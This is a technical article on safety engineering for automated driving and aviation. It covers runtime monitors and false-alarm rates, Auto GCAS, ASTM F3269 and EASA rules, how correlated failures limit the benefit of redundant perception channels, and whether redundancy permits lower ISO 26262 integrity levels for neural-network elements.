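Demonstrating the figure is difficult too. To do so with 95% confidence, using the formula for failure-free tests, testers would need about 750 cases in which the network missed a car, and the monitor would have to catch every one. At one miss per 10,000 encounters, they would have to record 7.5 million encounters. They could instead delete detections from existing recordings, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima did in their simulations. But the deleted cars would mostly be ordinary ones that the network had detected easily, so the test would be easier for the monitor than real driving.

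### False alarms

Any monitor that can trigger the brakes can also trigger them unnecessarily, which is itself a hazard. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) mentions manhole covers, which can cause spurious radar reflections, and lens flare, which distorts camera images. Either could set off a monitor that relies on the affected sensor.

In the earlier emergency brake example, the car was allowed to brake needlessly once every 50,000 kilometres. At 60 km/h and ten frames a second, that distance takes 833 hours and produces 30 million frames. A monitor that triggers the brakes after a single suspicious frame may therefore raise only one false alarm in 30 million frames.

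Detectors of unfamiliar inputs fall far short of this. Researchers commonly report a detector's performance at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, so the other 5% set off false alarms. At ten frames a second, that is one false alarm every two seconds.

Engineers can require the alarm to last for several frames before the system acts on it. If a false alarm occurred independently in 5% of frames, five in a row would occur about nine times in 30 million frames, which is still nine times the limit. False alarms in neighbouring frames are rarely independent, so the actual number of such runs would probably be much higher. Waiting for five frames also takes about half a second, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 7.5 metres, so the decision module in the braking example would have to switch that much earlier.

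Dangerous errors are also so rare that false alarms can outnumber them even if the monitor meets its limit. If a car half-blocks the lane once every 50 hours and the network misses one in 10,000 of these cars, it misses one every 500,000 hours. In that time, a monitor that brakes needlessly once every 833 hours will do so 600 times. Designers can reduce the harm from false alarms by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. The car could slow gently after a doubtful alarm, which harms few people if the alarm is wrong, and use emergency braking only when the evidence is stronger.

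### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) for fighter aircraft is a well-documented example of a monitor that can take full control from a complex controller, in this case the pilot. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started a recovery immediately. When that path reaches a safety buffer above the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up.

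Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor ordered the student three times to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

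The developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. During development, one pilot said that a single needless recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, leaving them with no protection.

In 1995, researchers studied when an automatic recovery counts as a nuisance by having pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles. Each pilot started a recovery on reaching the limit of what felt comfortable, then rated the timing, the aggressiveness of the manoeuvre and their own anxiety. The researchers measured how much longer the pilot could have waited and still just cleared the ground. From the results, they concluded that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it begins with less than 1.5 seconds left, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

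A carmaker could run the same kind of study to decide how late an emergency brake should act. But the study measured what pilots accept, not how many collisions the monitor catches. Hobbs and colleagues also cite a reliability of 98% for the system, a single figure that doesn't separate missed collisions from needless recoveries.

Auto GCAS also has a much easier perception task than a car. The terrain it must avoid is fixed, so it can look up the ground in a stored elevation map. A car on a motorway has no map that shows where another driver has just stopped.

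### Run-time assurance under ASTM F3269

ASTM's standard, with the number F3269, turns this pattern into requirements, mainly for unmanned aircraft. It applies to a "complex function", which may be a neural network or a bought-in component that nobody developed under the usual aviation rules. Four components surround it, and engineers must develop all four to the level of assurance that the safety assessment requires:

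- The input manager checks incoming data before the other components use it.
- The safety monitor compares the behaviour of the aircraft or the complex function with set limits.
- A recovery function keeps the aircraft safe when the complex function misbehaves.
- The switch ensures that exactly one source controls the output at any time.

The designer sets outer bounds and a tighter threshold at which the monitor acts. The system has failed if the aircraft crosses the outer bounds. The distance between the threshold and the outer bounds must therefore allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, much like the 25.3 metres in the braking example.

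The standard also requires designers to calculate where the protection works. If *D*(monitor) is the set of conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and *D*(recovery) the set in which at least one recovery function works, the coverage is

*D* = *D*(monitor) ∩ *D*(recovery)

Designers may use the system only within this set. For example, Auto GCAS could detect that a slow aircraft was about to hit the ground, but pulling up at too low a speed could make the aircraft uncontrollable. Below a certain speed, the system therefore informs the pilot instead of activating. Similarly, a car's monitor might detect an obstacle on an icy road where the brakes cannot stop the car.

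*Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems*, a 2020 presentation by the aerospace supplier Collins Aerospace, claims that this kind of architecture ensures that unexpected behavior in a learned component does not affect system safety. The company's claim can hold only within the architecture's coverage and only if the monitor receives correct data. ASTM tells designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

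The data requirement is the hardest to transfer to a car. The monitor and the recovery function may use only data that the input manager has checked, for example by testing ranges, comparing values with known models of behaviour or voting among redundant sensors. These methods suit altitude and airspeed, but a neural network's list of objects can pass every range check even if the stopped car is missing from it.

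ASTM requires the monitor to detect behaviour that will take the aircraft out of its safe state ("shall"), but only recommends that the designer achieve an acceptable false-alarm rate ("should"). This may be reasonable for a small drone that can recover by climbing or hovering in an empty sky. A car in dense traffic needs a binding limit on false alarms, because braking unnecessarily can itself be dangerous.

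### EASA's proposals

European aviation rules for AI are still in preparation. On 10 November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). EASA wrote it in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and wants to maintain aviation's current level of safety. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to the rules for individual areas of aviation (Bailey, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025).

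In a separate consultation open until 12 August 2026, EASA (2026) sought comments on a new issue of its concept paper on AI. Earlier guidance covered AI that assists people or works with them. The new issue adds "advanced automation", where the person may be at a remote site or absent, and extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

If nobody is on board an aircraft, the monitor and the recovery function have to notice a bad command and respond to it without a pilot. Auto GCAS already does this in the few seconds before an impending crash, but it then returns control to a pilot. An aircraft with no pilot on board needs a recovery function that can also complete the flight or land.

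### When one network does everything

The checks described so far use interfaces between the elements, especially the object list between perception and planning. An end-to-end network has no such list because it turns camera images directly into a path or a steering command. Rueß and Burton base their analysis on separate perception and planning stages, and mention an experimental Nvidia driving system as an exception.

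Engineers can still check the network's input and output. A detector can flag unfamiliar images, and a path checker can examine the output if the network produces a path. If the network produces only the current steering angle and braking force, the checker must first predict the car's path, but one command reveals little about the next two seconds. The checker also needs a list of objects, which must now come from another source.

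Developers can train the network to output an object list along with the path. The list helps them understand errors, but it is weak evidence of safety. The network may list a stopped car correctly and still plan a path through it, because nothing forces the path to depend on the list. A checker could detect that contradiction. But if the network fails to detect the car at all, the car will probably be missing from the list too, and the checker will find no contradiction.

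A separate source of perception avoids this problem. Makers such as Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz describe running a conventional stack, with its own perception and planning software, in parallel with an end-to-end network. These are company claims, and they do not establish how many of the network's errors the conventional stack would catch. That depends on how often the stack detects obstacles the network misses, how often it rejects a safe path, and which output the car follows when the two disagree.

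The car still needs the network to merge smoothly into dense traffic and predict what a hesitant driver will do. The conventional stack can overrule the network without these abilities because, like the path checker, it has a simpler task. It has to recognise when a path leads into something solid and have a stopping manoeuvre ready for that case. If engineers make it more cautious than this, it will reject good paths, and the car will drive only as well as the conventional stack allows.

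A backup controller's perception still has to work when the neural network's fails. Two separate programs that use the same cameras can both miss a stopped car in the same glare, so running them side by side does not by itself make their errors independent.

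## How much safety does redundancy add when channels can fail together?

The perception budget for the half-blocked lane allows about four failures in ten million encounters. Engineers can meet it with less reliable networks if they build several channels, each a complete path from a sensor to a decision to brake, so that a collision requires more than one channel to fail in the same encounter. The added safety depends on how often a single cause, such as an oddly parked car, makes several channels fail together.

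### The arithmetic of two-out-of-three voting

In two-out-of-three voting, the car brakes when at least two of its three channels signal it to. If one channel misses an obstacle, the other two still trigger the brakes, so the car fails to brake only when at least two channels miss it.

Let the channels miss with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, and assume for now that the misses are independent. Channels 1 and 2 then both miss with probability *p*₁*p*₂, and the same holds for the other two pairs. The sum of the three products counts an encounter that all three channels miss three times, once for each pair. It should count once, so we subtract it twice:

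*P* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃

For three equally good channels with a small miss probability *p*, this is roughly 3*p*².

Werling and colleagues apply the formula to three sensors that miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. The cautious formula they used for the half-blocked lane gives miss probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The voter then fails with probability 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, or about once in 91,000 encounters. Reaching the same estimate by testing the system as a whole would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, roughly 100 times as many.

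The half-blocked lane needs an even lower rate. To stay within 4 × 10⁻⁷, each of three equal channels could miss the stopped car at most once in about 2,700 encounters. By the same estimate, 2,700 staged encounters without a miss would support that figure, and one set of test drives could test all three sensors at once. A single perception system would need 2.5 million encounters without a miss.

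Voting also protects against false alarms. Suppose each channel independently misses one real obstacle in 1,000 and reports an obstacle in one of 1,000 clear situations:

| Channels that must call for braking | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The only channel | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Any one of three | 1 in 1 billion | 3 in 1,000 |
| Any two of three | 3 in 1 million | 3 in 1 million |
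| All three | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The earlier fault tree used the "any one of three" rule, which misses the fewest obstacles but makes the car brake whenever any sensor reports a phantom obstacle. Of the three rules, only two-out-of-three is better than a single channel in both columns.

### BMW's three channels

In the example design, camera, radar and lidar each have a separate channel. Every channel goes through the same steps:

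1. A neural network tracks the position and speed of objects.
2. The channel checks whether an object is in the car's own lane.
3. It calculates the safety distance for the current speed, with margins for delays and for errors in perception and control.
4. If the object is closer than that, the channel requests emergency braking.

A simple voter applies the brakes when two channels request it. A fourth path, the comfort channel, handles ordinary driving. The emergency braking takes effect only if the comfort channel does not respond strongly enough, so safety does not depend on the comfort channel, and its planner can be as complicated as smooth driving requires. In the production car, the comfort channel combines data from all the sensors, and the system switches to a safe fallback path if the car violates the safety limits calculated from at least two individual sensors.

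The alternative to voting is to merge all the sensor data into one picture and make a single decision from it. A merged picture can reveal an object that voting would discard because each sensor detects it only faintly. But *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that the sensing subsystems are then no longer independent. If mud covers the camera, a program designed around all three sensors may be unable to interpret the scene from the other two.

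Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, try to combine the two approaches. In their concept, each sensor has its own encoder, a network that turns raw data into internal numbers, and all the encoders feed one shared representation. They compare this with the independent subsystems of ISO 26262, but leave verifying independence to future work. The implementation they outline, however, projects the lidar data onto the camera image before one network processes both. The car would have two sensors but only one channel, because an error in that network would affect everything after it.

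### One cause, three failures

In a common-cause failure, one shared cause makes several channels fail, as when ice blocked the speed probes of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Even if only a small share of channel failures are of this kind, they can account for most of the probability that all the channels fail together.

Take three channels that each miss 0.2% of obstacles. If the misses are independent, the voter fails with a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. Now let 5% of each channel's misses come from a cause that defeats all three at once. These shared misses alone make the voter fail with a probability of

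0.05 × 0.002 = 1 × 10⁻⁴

The remaining misses are independent and add about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The total is 1.11 × 10⁻⁴, about nine times what the formula that assumes independence predicts.

Improving the channels also helps less than the formula predicts. If engineers halve every channel's miss rate but 5% of the misses are still shared, the voter fails about half as often, rather than the predicted quarter.

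For the half-blocked lane, shared misses would have to be extremely rare. If each channel misses the stopped car in 3 out of 10,000 encounters, independent misses use up 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ of the budget, leaving room for only about one in 2,300 of a channel's misses to be shared. Testers would need 7.7 million encounters to observe even 2,300 misses, more than they would need to test the whole perception system directly.

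Engineers face the same difficulty whenever they try to prove independence from data alone. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculate that showing the errors of two channels are sufficiently uncorrelated would take about as much data as testing the combined system directly.

The pedestrian example has this problem too. If no two misses coincided in the 1,000 encounters, the voter never failed, and the cautious estimate for the voter by itself is 1/1002. The predicted 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ is about 90 times lower, entirely because of the assumption of independence. Engineers therefore have to justify that assumption from what they know about the causes of failure.

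### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem long before neural networks. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a vote among the versions decides the output. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes and repeats their experiment.

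Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, working without contact, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometric calculations, caused most of the joint failures.

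Eckhardt and Lee's model explains how this can happen even if the teams never influence each other. Some inputs are harder than others, for instance because the specification is ambiguous there. Let *θ*(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input *x*. Two separately written versions both fail on that input with probability *θ*(*x*)², and averaging over all inputs gives

*probability that both fail* = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

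The first term is the prediction under independence. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard.

The effect can be large. In a hypothetical example, the stopped car stands at an unusual angle in 1% of half-blocked lanes. Each channel misses 10% of these cars and 0.1% of the others, so its average miss rate is again about 0.2%. Although the channels' misses are independent within each kind of car, the two-out-of-three voter fails with a probability of 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, about 24 times what the formula gives for the average rate.

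Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions made by different methods, A and B, so that an input can be hard for one and easy for the other:

*probability that both fail* = (average of *θ*ᴬ) × (average of *θ*ᴮ) + covariance of *θ*ᴬ and *θ*ᴮ

The covariance can be negative, in which case the two channels fail together less often than independent channels would. Suppose the camera channel misses 10% of one rare group of cars and the radar channel misses 10% of a different group of the same size, while each misses 0.1% of everything else. The probability that both miss the same car is then 3.0 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ under independence. This possibility is the best theoretical argument for using sensors that work on different physical principles. Low sun, for example, can blind a camera but does not affect radar.

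### Programs written by AI models

Ron and colleagues replaced the programmers with AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, 48 of which produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On the million random inputs, 27 of these programs made no errors. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

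Using a different language or a different agent did not remove the overlap. One part of the specification requires a check of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. A vote among programs that share this mistake therefore produces the wrong answer.

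Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote across all 17,296 possible groups of three. The improvement looks smaller if we exclude one program that failed 10,469 times, because the average for the other single programs is about 173. Ron and colleagues also report that 11,844 of the groups never failed, but 10,296 of these must contain at least two of the 27 faultless programs, which would win any vote. The worst group failed on 419 inputs. Voting was therefore good at suppressing one bad program but much weaker against a mistake that several programs shared.

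Other studies of AI-written programs have also found correlated errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites work by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining different models produced less than half the reliability gain expected if their errors were independent. It also cites a finding by Goel and colleagues that the errors of more capable models correlate more strongly. If that also holds for perception networks, improving every channel could make the channels more alike. A plausible reason for the correlation is that developers train on overlapping public data and often start from the same base models.

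*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes to measure this as "redundancy effectiveness", the gain voting achieves divided by the gain expected if channels failed independently. The measure is useful for ordinary software but can mislead when safety is at stake. In the shared-cause example above, voting achieves 95% of the expected gain, yet the system fails nine times as often as it would if failures were independent.

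### Different data, different designs, different sensors

Programs written by coding agents are an imperfect guide to perception, because a pedestrian detector and a geometry routine fail for different reasons. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small image classifiers to recognise handwritten letters or sort photographs into ten classes, and measured the correlation between the errors of the two networks in each pair. A correlation of 0 means the errors have no linear relation, and 1 means the networks fail on exactly the same images.

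| What differed between the two networks | Letters | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random starting point of training | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| The architecture | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| The training data | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Architecture, data and method of initialisation | 0.58 | 0.65 |

A different architecture made practically no difference. Separate training data lowered the correlation, but the networks also became less accurate. For photographs, average accuracy fell from about 72% to 66%. From these averages, one can calculate that both networks were wrong on about 22% of the photographs when they shared training data and about 26% when they did not, so joint failures became more common even though the correlation fell.

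Training the networks explicitly to make different errors had a similar drawback. Gottschalk and colleagues could bring the average correlation down to zero, but the individual networks got worse. The researchers also sorted the images by how uncertain the two networks were. Where both were most confident, their errors coincided almost completely, so agreement between two confident networks is weak evidence that they are right.

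For two channels of equal quality, where only a double miss causes a failure, the correlation *ρ* enters the calculation as

*probability that both fail* ≈ *ρp* + *p*²

When each network has a failure probability *p* of 0.1% and the correlation *ρ* between their failures is 0.6, the second network removes only 40% of the failures. Even at *ρ* = 0.01, the pair fails 11 times as often as two independent networks would. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that a direct test of perception against the human fatality rate on German roads would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent networks would reduce this to 52 million, but at *ρ* = 0.01 the figure is about 37 billion.

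They then gave each network a different view of the same object, using up to five flat projections of three-dimensional digits to stand in for different sensors. This reduced the correlation more efficiently than the other remedies, but the networks were still far from independent. These are toy problems with error rates far above those of a car, and projections of one shape are much more alike than a camera image and a radar echo. The experiments show that engineers cannot assume independence. Neither they nor the other works discussed here give a correlation for real sensors. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes itself as only a starting point for such research.

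In BMW's example, the team trains the three networks on independent data sets to make simultaneous failures less likely. The evidence from the classifiers suggests that this measure alone would be weak and that most of the protection has to come from the different sensors.

### What different sensors still share

Using different sensors protects against some causes of joint failure better than others. Werling and colleagues give an example that applies to the half-blocked lane: radar and lidar algorithms both sometimes struggle to distinguish a stationary object from the background. If both miss the stopped car for this reason, they outvote the camera, and the approaching car does not brake even though the camera detected the obstacle.

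Some causes of joint failure lie outside the sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a classification of faults in cameras, lidar and radar, separates conditions that redundancy handles fairly well, such as direct sunlight on a camera, from those that undermine it. Software can freeze or delay the data before the system combines them. A calibration error can shift positions while every sensor appears healthy. For example, if three channels share a reference for "straight ahead" that is wrong by one degree, all of them place a car 40 metres away about 70 centimetres too far to one side, and all three might wrongly show the lane as clear.

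*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that vote on a decision: diversity among the voters does not help if they all receive the same faulty evidence. BMW's channels all use the car's own speed and the position of the lane. Werling and colleagues omit errors in both inputs from their example for simplicity, and note that the lane estimate combines camera and map data.

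Engineers can prevent some shared faults by technical means, such as separate computers. For shared weaknesses in perception, Werling and colleagues recommend accounting for the dependence in the calculation. They measure each channel's performance within a specific scenario, so every estimate already reflects how hard it is to detect a stationary car. They can then split the data further by suspected cause. In the example of cars at unusual angles, a team that measured the two groups separately and applied the voting formula to each would get the correct result.

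This works only for causes that the team has found. To find them, Werling and colleagues suggest planned experiments on a test track, which they illustrate with simulated data. In their example, a team suspects that four factors affect how far away a channel detects the stopped car: the car's sideways offset, its angle, the automated car's speed, and rain. The team first changes one factor at a time, in 100 runs, and finds that offset and speed matter. It then tries all 16 combinations of high and low values six times each. These 96 runs show that the angle matters too, but only at high speed. The first experiment missed this because it varied the angle only at low speed.

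A factor with a small effect on each channel can still be important if it affects several of them, because it can make them fail together. Werling and colleagues therefore keep such factors in the model.

### The simulation of the half-blocked lane

Werling and colleagues combine all this in a simulation of the half-blocked lane, using illustrative numbers. Each run starts with random values for the automated car's speed and the stopped car's position and angle. The simulation then draws a detection distance for each channel that depends on those values. It calculates when the automated car brakes and whether, and how fast, it hits the stopped car, and then estimates the probability of injury.

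In this model, a channel requests braking when it has detected the stopped car and that car is within the safety distance. The approaching car brakes on the second request, at the middle of the three distances at which the channels request braking.

An example with invented figures shows why speed matters so much. The automated car's brakes respond after 0.3 seconds and then slow it at 7 m/s², and its three channels first detect the stopped car at 40, 18 and 12 metres. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), the automated car needs 20.6 metres to stop. The first channel requests braking at that distance, but the voter has to wait until the second channel detects the stopped car at 18 metres, so the automated car hits it at 6 m/s. At 10 m/s, the automated car needs only 10.1 metres to stop. All three channels have detected the stopped car by then, so the automated car stops in time.

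In 100,000 simulated encounters, the average probability of a severe or fatal injury was 5.6 × 10⁻⁵. At 0.02 encounters per hour, this gives 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour. The budget for all scenarios, based on the accident rate of human drivers, was 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. In this one scenario, a design with three different sensors and a majority vote produced more than seven times the injury rate allowed for all scenarios combined.

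Werling and colleagues found that the car's own speed was the main source of the risk. At higher speeds, all three channels had a shorter detection distance. Each channel waits for a consistent series of readings before it reports an object, to avoid false alarms, and a faster car travels further in that time. A faster car also needs more distance to brake. More accurate brake control would have made little difference to the risk.

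They rejected a shorter wait because it would have caused more needless braking, and a lower maximum speed because it would have made the system available too rarely. Data from customers' cars showed that vehicles were stopping between the lanes because the next lane was congested. They therefore limited how much faster the automated car may drive than the traffic beside it, so that it slows down where a half-blocked lane is likely and keeps its normal speed elsewhere.

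Werling and colleagues say they chose the limit to keep the system within the overall budget, but they do not give the resulting injury rate. The limit gives all three channels more time at once. At high speed, a fourth sensor that needed the same series of readings would also have detected the stopped car later.

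## Does redundancy allow a lower integrity level for the AI element?

If two independent elements can each prevent the same hazard, ISO 26262 may let engineers develop them to lower integrity levels than the hazard would otherwise require. The standard calls this decomposition. Automotive SPIN's *Experience with ASIL Decomposition* (2011) notes that a lower level usually takes less labour, time and tooling, which makes decomposition attractive to carmakers. Engineers disagree about whether decomposition works for channels that contain neural networks.

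### The rule and its two conditions

A requirement normally passes its level down unchanged. Every requirement that engineers derive from an ASIL D hazard is also ASIL D, and a requirement that serves several hazards takes the highest of their levels. Decomposition is the exception. Engineers may meet an ASIL D requirement with any of these pairs:

- two elements at ASIL B
- one element at ASIL C and one at ASIL A
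- one element at ASIL D and one unrated element (QM)

If A counts as 1, B as 2, C as 3, D as 4 and QM as 0, each pair adds up to 4. The same arithmetic works for the lower levels, so an ASIL B requirement can go to two elements at ASIL A. The sum is only a memory aid, because the levels don't measure amounts of safety.

Redundancy allows a lower integrity level only if the elements are sufficiently independent and each can satisfy the original requirement by itself, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018). *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) states that both elements keep the original level if they are not independent enough.

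### Two emergency-braking examples

Suppose a car must slow at 6 m/s² or more whenever the braking logic commands an emergency stop, and this requirement is rated ASIL D. Engineers install two brake controllers with separate processors, power supplies and software, and either can produce 6 m/s² alone. If a software defect disables one, the other still slows the car as required. Because the controllers are independent and each can meet the requirement alone, the team can develop each to ASIL B.

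A small change to the design can break either condition. If both controllers draw power from the same battery, they are no longer independent. If the second controller can brake at only 3 m/s², a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) needs 37.5 metres to brake to a stop instead of 18.75. That controller would still make many collisions less severe, but it doesn't meet the requirement by itself.

Decomposition also applies to one requirement at a time. Either controller can brake the car on its own, so the second controller doesn't protect against needless braking and is another possible source of it. If the requirement to avoid needless braking has ASIL C, both controllers have to meet ASIL C, and the team can lower the integrity level by only one step instead of two.

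In the second example, a camera channel and a radar channel can each detect the stopped car in the half-blocked lane and trigger the brakes. Assume that their errors are independent and that each misses the car in 3 out of 10,000 encounters. Both then miss it in 9 × 10⁻⁸ of encounters, well within the perception budget of 4 × 10⁻⁷. But each channel alone misses the car 750 times as often as the budget allows. Neither satisfies the original requirement by itself, so engineers can't use decomposition.

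### BMW's objection

Werling and colleagues reach the same conclusion and keep ASIL B for all three of their channels and for the voter. They note that the channels' integrity level could in principle be lower, because the voter keeps a software or hardware error in one channel from affecting the car. But every channel sometimes misses its target, so none complies with the original requirement by itself.

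The condition makes sense for a brake controller, which always does its job unless it has a defect, but a pedestrian detector with no defects will still miss some pedestrians. Werling and colleagues therefore suggest checking the conditions with a numerical analysis of how software faults and performance limits interact. They don't carry out the analysis, because it needs assumptions that the industry would first have to agree on, for instance in a revised standard. ISO's catalogue has listed *Road vehicles* (2018), the part of ISO 26262 that contains the decomposition rule, as due for revision since July 2024.

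A rough version of the analysis shows what is at stake. Let *q* be the probability that a channel misses the stopped car because of its perception limits, and *f* the probability that a software fault disables the channel in that encounter. If all these events are independent and rare, the two-out-of-three voter fails with a probability of about

3(*q* + *f*)²

With *q* at 3 × 10⁻⁴, the result stays within the budget of 4 × 10⁻⁷ if *f* is below about 6.5 × 10⁻⁵, or one encounter in 15,000. A single channel with perfect perception would need *f* below 4 × 10⁻⁷. Redundancy therefore loosens the limit on software faults by a factor of about 160, which is more than two levels on the scale of IEC 61508. On these numbers, Werling and colleagues have a good case for a lower level.

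Nobody can measure *f*, so the industry would have to agree on a value for software at each level, such as one disabled channel in 20,000 encounters for ASIL A. Werling and colleagues separately propose a mapping between ASILs and failure probabilities, like the one in IEC 61508, which could supply such values. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because a defect in the code that handles partly hidden objects would show up in the encounters where the networks are weakest.

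### Would a narrower reading of the standard help?

A reasonable counterargument to BMW's position is that a detector complies with ISO 26262 as long as it works as designed, and that its misses are a matter for ISO 21448. ISO's scope statement for this part of ISO 26262 supports this argument because it excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system works when nothing is faulty. The second condition would then concern only faults, and the team could develop the channels to lower integrity levels.

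However, two separate analyses can overlook what happens when a fault and a miss coincide. If a software fault silences one channel, the voter needs a request from both of the others. At least one of them misses the car in about 6 in 10,000 encounters, which is 1,500 times the budget. Engineers who analysed only faults would treat the two remaining channels as sufficient, and those who analysed only misses would assume that all three were running. The car is safe enough only if a channel is rarely silent, which depends on how carefully the team developed the software. The narrower reading may therefore lead to the right level, but engineers would need to calculate the effects of faults and misses together to confirm it.

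### Proposals for redundant AI elements

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) names decomposition as the only known way to lower a component's integrity level after the hazard analysis. It also proposes three or more learned components with different models, training data and development teams. A wrong output from one of them could then count as a "safe fault", ISO 26262's term for a hardware fault that doesn't significantly raise the probability of a hazard.

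This proposal requires each component to detect its own faults and stop its output. That works for a crashed program, but a network that misses a stopped car has no fault to detect and will keep reporting a clear lane. The argument also depends on how often the whole group fails, whereas the decomposition rule requires each member to be sufficient by itself. Much like BMW's, the argument is a reason to change the rule, but it doesn't show that redundant networks satisfy the current one.

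*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) suggests diversifying learned components by using different kinds of models and different training data. This addresses only the independence condition, and the classifier experiments described earlier suggest it would do little to make the components independent.

In their January 2026 paper on transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, Kirchner and colleagues apply the idea to the sensor encoders inside a single network. They write that if one sensor fails, the other encoders keep supplying the shared representation and the system continues with "degraded but acceptable" performance, provided the remaining sensors contain enough information for the task.

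That proviso assumes much of what the second condition requires engineers to show. It is also weaker than the condition, because the network can fail to use the information even when a sensor records enough of it. For example, the lidar data may contain dozens of reflections from the stopped car, and the network may still treat them as background. This is BMW's objection again, and the paper doesn't address it.

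Kirchner and colleagues also compare their network's merging step to a voter. A two-out-of-three voter has only eight possible input combinations, and an engineer can check them all in a few minutes. A learned merging step weighs the sensors differently in every scene, so nobody can check it this way. The paper presents no experiments, and the implementation it outlines has only one channel for detecting obstacles. The paper may be a useful starting point for systems that keep working after a sensor failure, but it gives no grounds for a lower integrity level.

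### The rules in IEC 61508 and aviation

IEC 61508 grades an element's "systematic capability" from SC 1 to SC 4. A higher grade means that the way the element was developed justifies more confidence that design errors will not stop the safety function from working. Two elements can together count as one grade higher if they are sufficiently independent and a design error in one causes a failure only in combination with an error in the other.

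This rule seems to suit voting channels better than ISO 26262 does, because it is based on how an error affects the whole function. But each network would first need its own systematic capability. That capability depends on the development methods, and engineers generally read the current edition as not recommending AI.

Aviation engineers use ARP4754B, a guideline for developing civil aircraft that SAE published in December 2023. According to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, it keeps the core principles of the previous edition. Analysts start from the guideline's "functional failure set", which FAA Software & AEH Conference's *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (2008) defines as one member, or a specific group of members, whose anomalous behaviour leads to a failure of the whole aircraft or system.

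Suppose an aircraft descends into the ground only if its altitude estimator and an independent terrain monitor are both wrong. The estimator and the monitor then form a functional failure set with two members. Because the result would be catastrophic, the set needs level A, the strictest level in aviation. (In cars, ASIL A is the mildest rated level.) Engineers can develop one member to level A and the other to level C or higher, or both to level B.

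| Standard | How two independent elements can reach the highest level | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | B and B, C and A, or D and QM | Each element must meet the original requirement by itself |
| IEC 61508 | SC 3 and SC 3 | The combination gains one level, and engineers can claim the gain only once |
| ARP4754B | B and B, or A and C | No member may be below C if the failure is catastrophic |

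The aviation rule is stricter than ISO 26262 about the weaker member, which must always have a rating if the failure is catastrophic. Its independence requirements also cover two matters, which the contents list of *ARP-4754A ==> Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* calls functional independence and item development independence. For the first, engineers have to consider whether both members could inherit the same mistake from their requirements, and for the second, whether both could contain the same design mistake.

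### Aviation's limits on AI

For AI, EASA adds restrictions in the March 2024 issue of its concept paper. Applicants may use ARP4754B to assign a level to each AI constituent, the part of the system that contains the trained model, but they may not reduce the level of any item within it. For example, if the constituent has level C, engineers can't replace its network with two redundant networks at level D. EASA also initially won't accept AI constituents that contain any items at level A or B.

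The ban on reductions leads to much the same result as BMW's reading of ISO 26262, but for a different reason. EASA cites limited operating experience and a lack of accepted methods for some objectives at the highest levels, and it intends to revisit the limits. It also tells applicants to check that redundant items have uncorrelated errors.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) interprets the rule to mean that an AI element gets no credit merely for being part of a larger system. However, EASA allows separate AI constituents to have different levels. An AI altitude estimator at level C therefore seems acceptable if it is paired with a conventional terrain monitor that meets level A, the strictest level.

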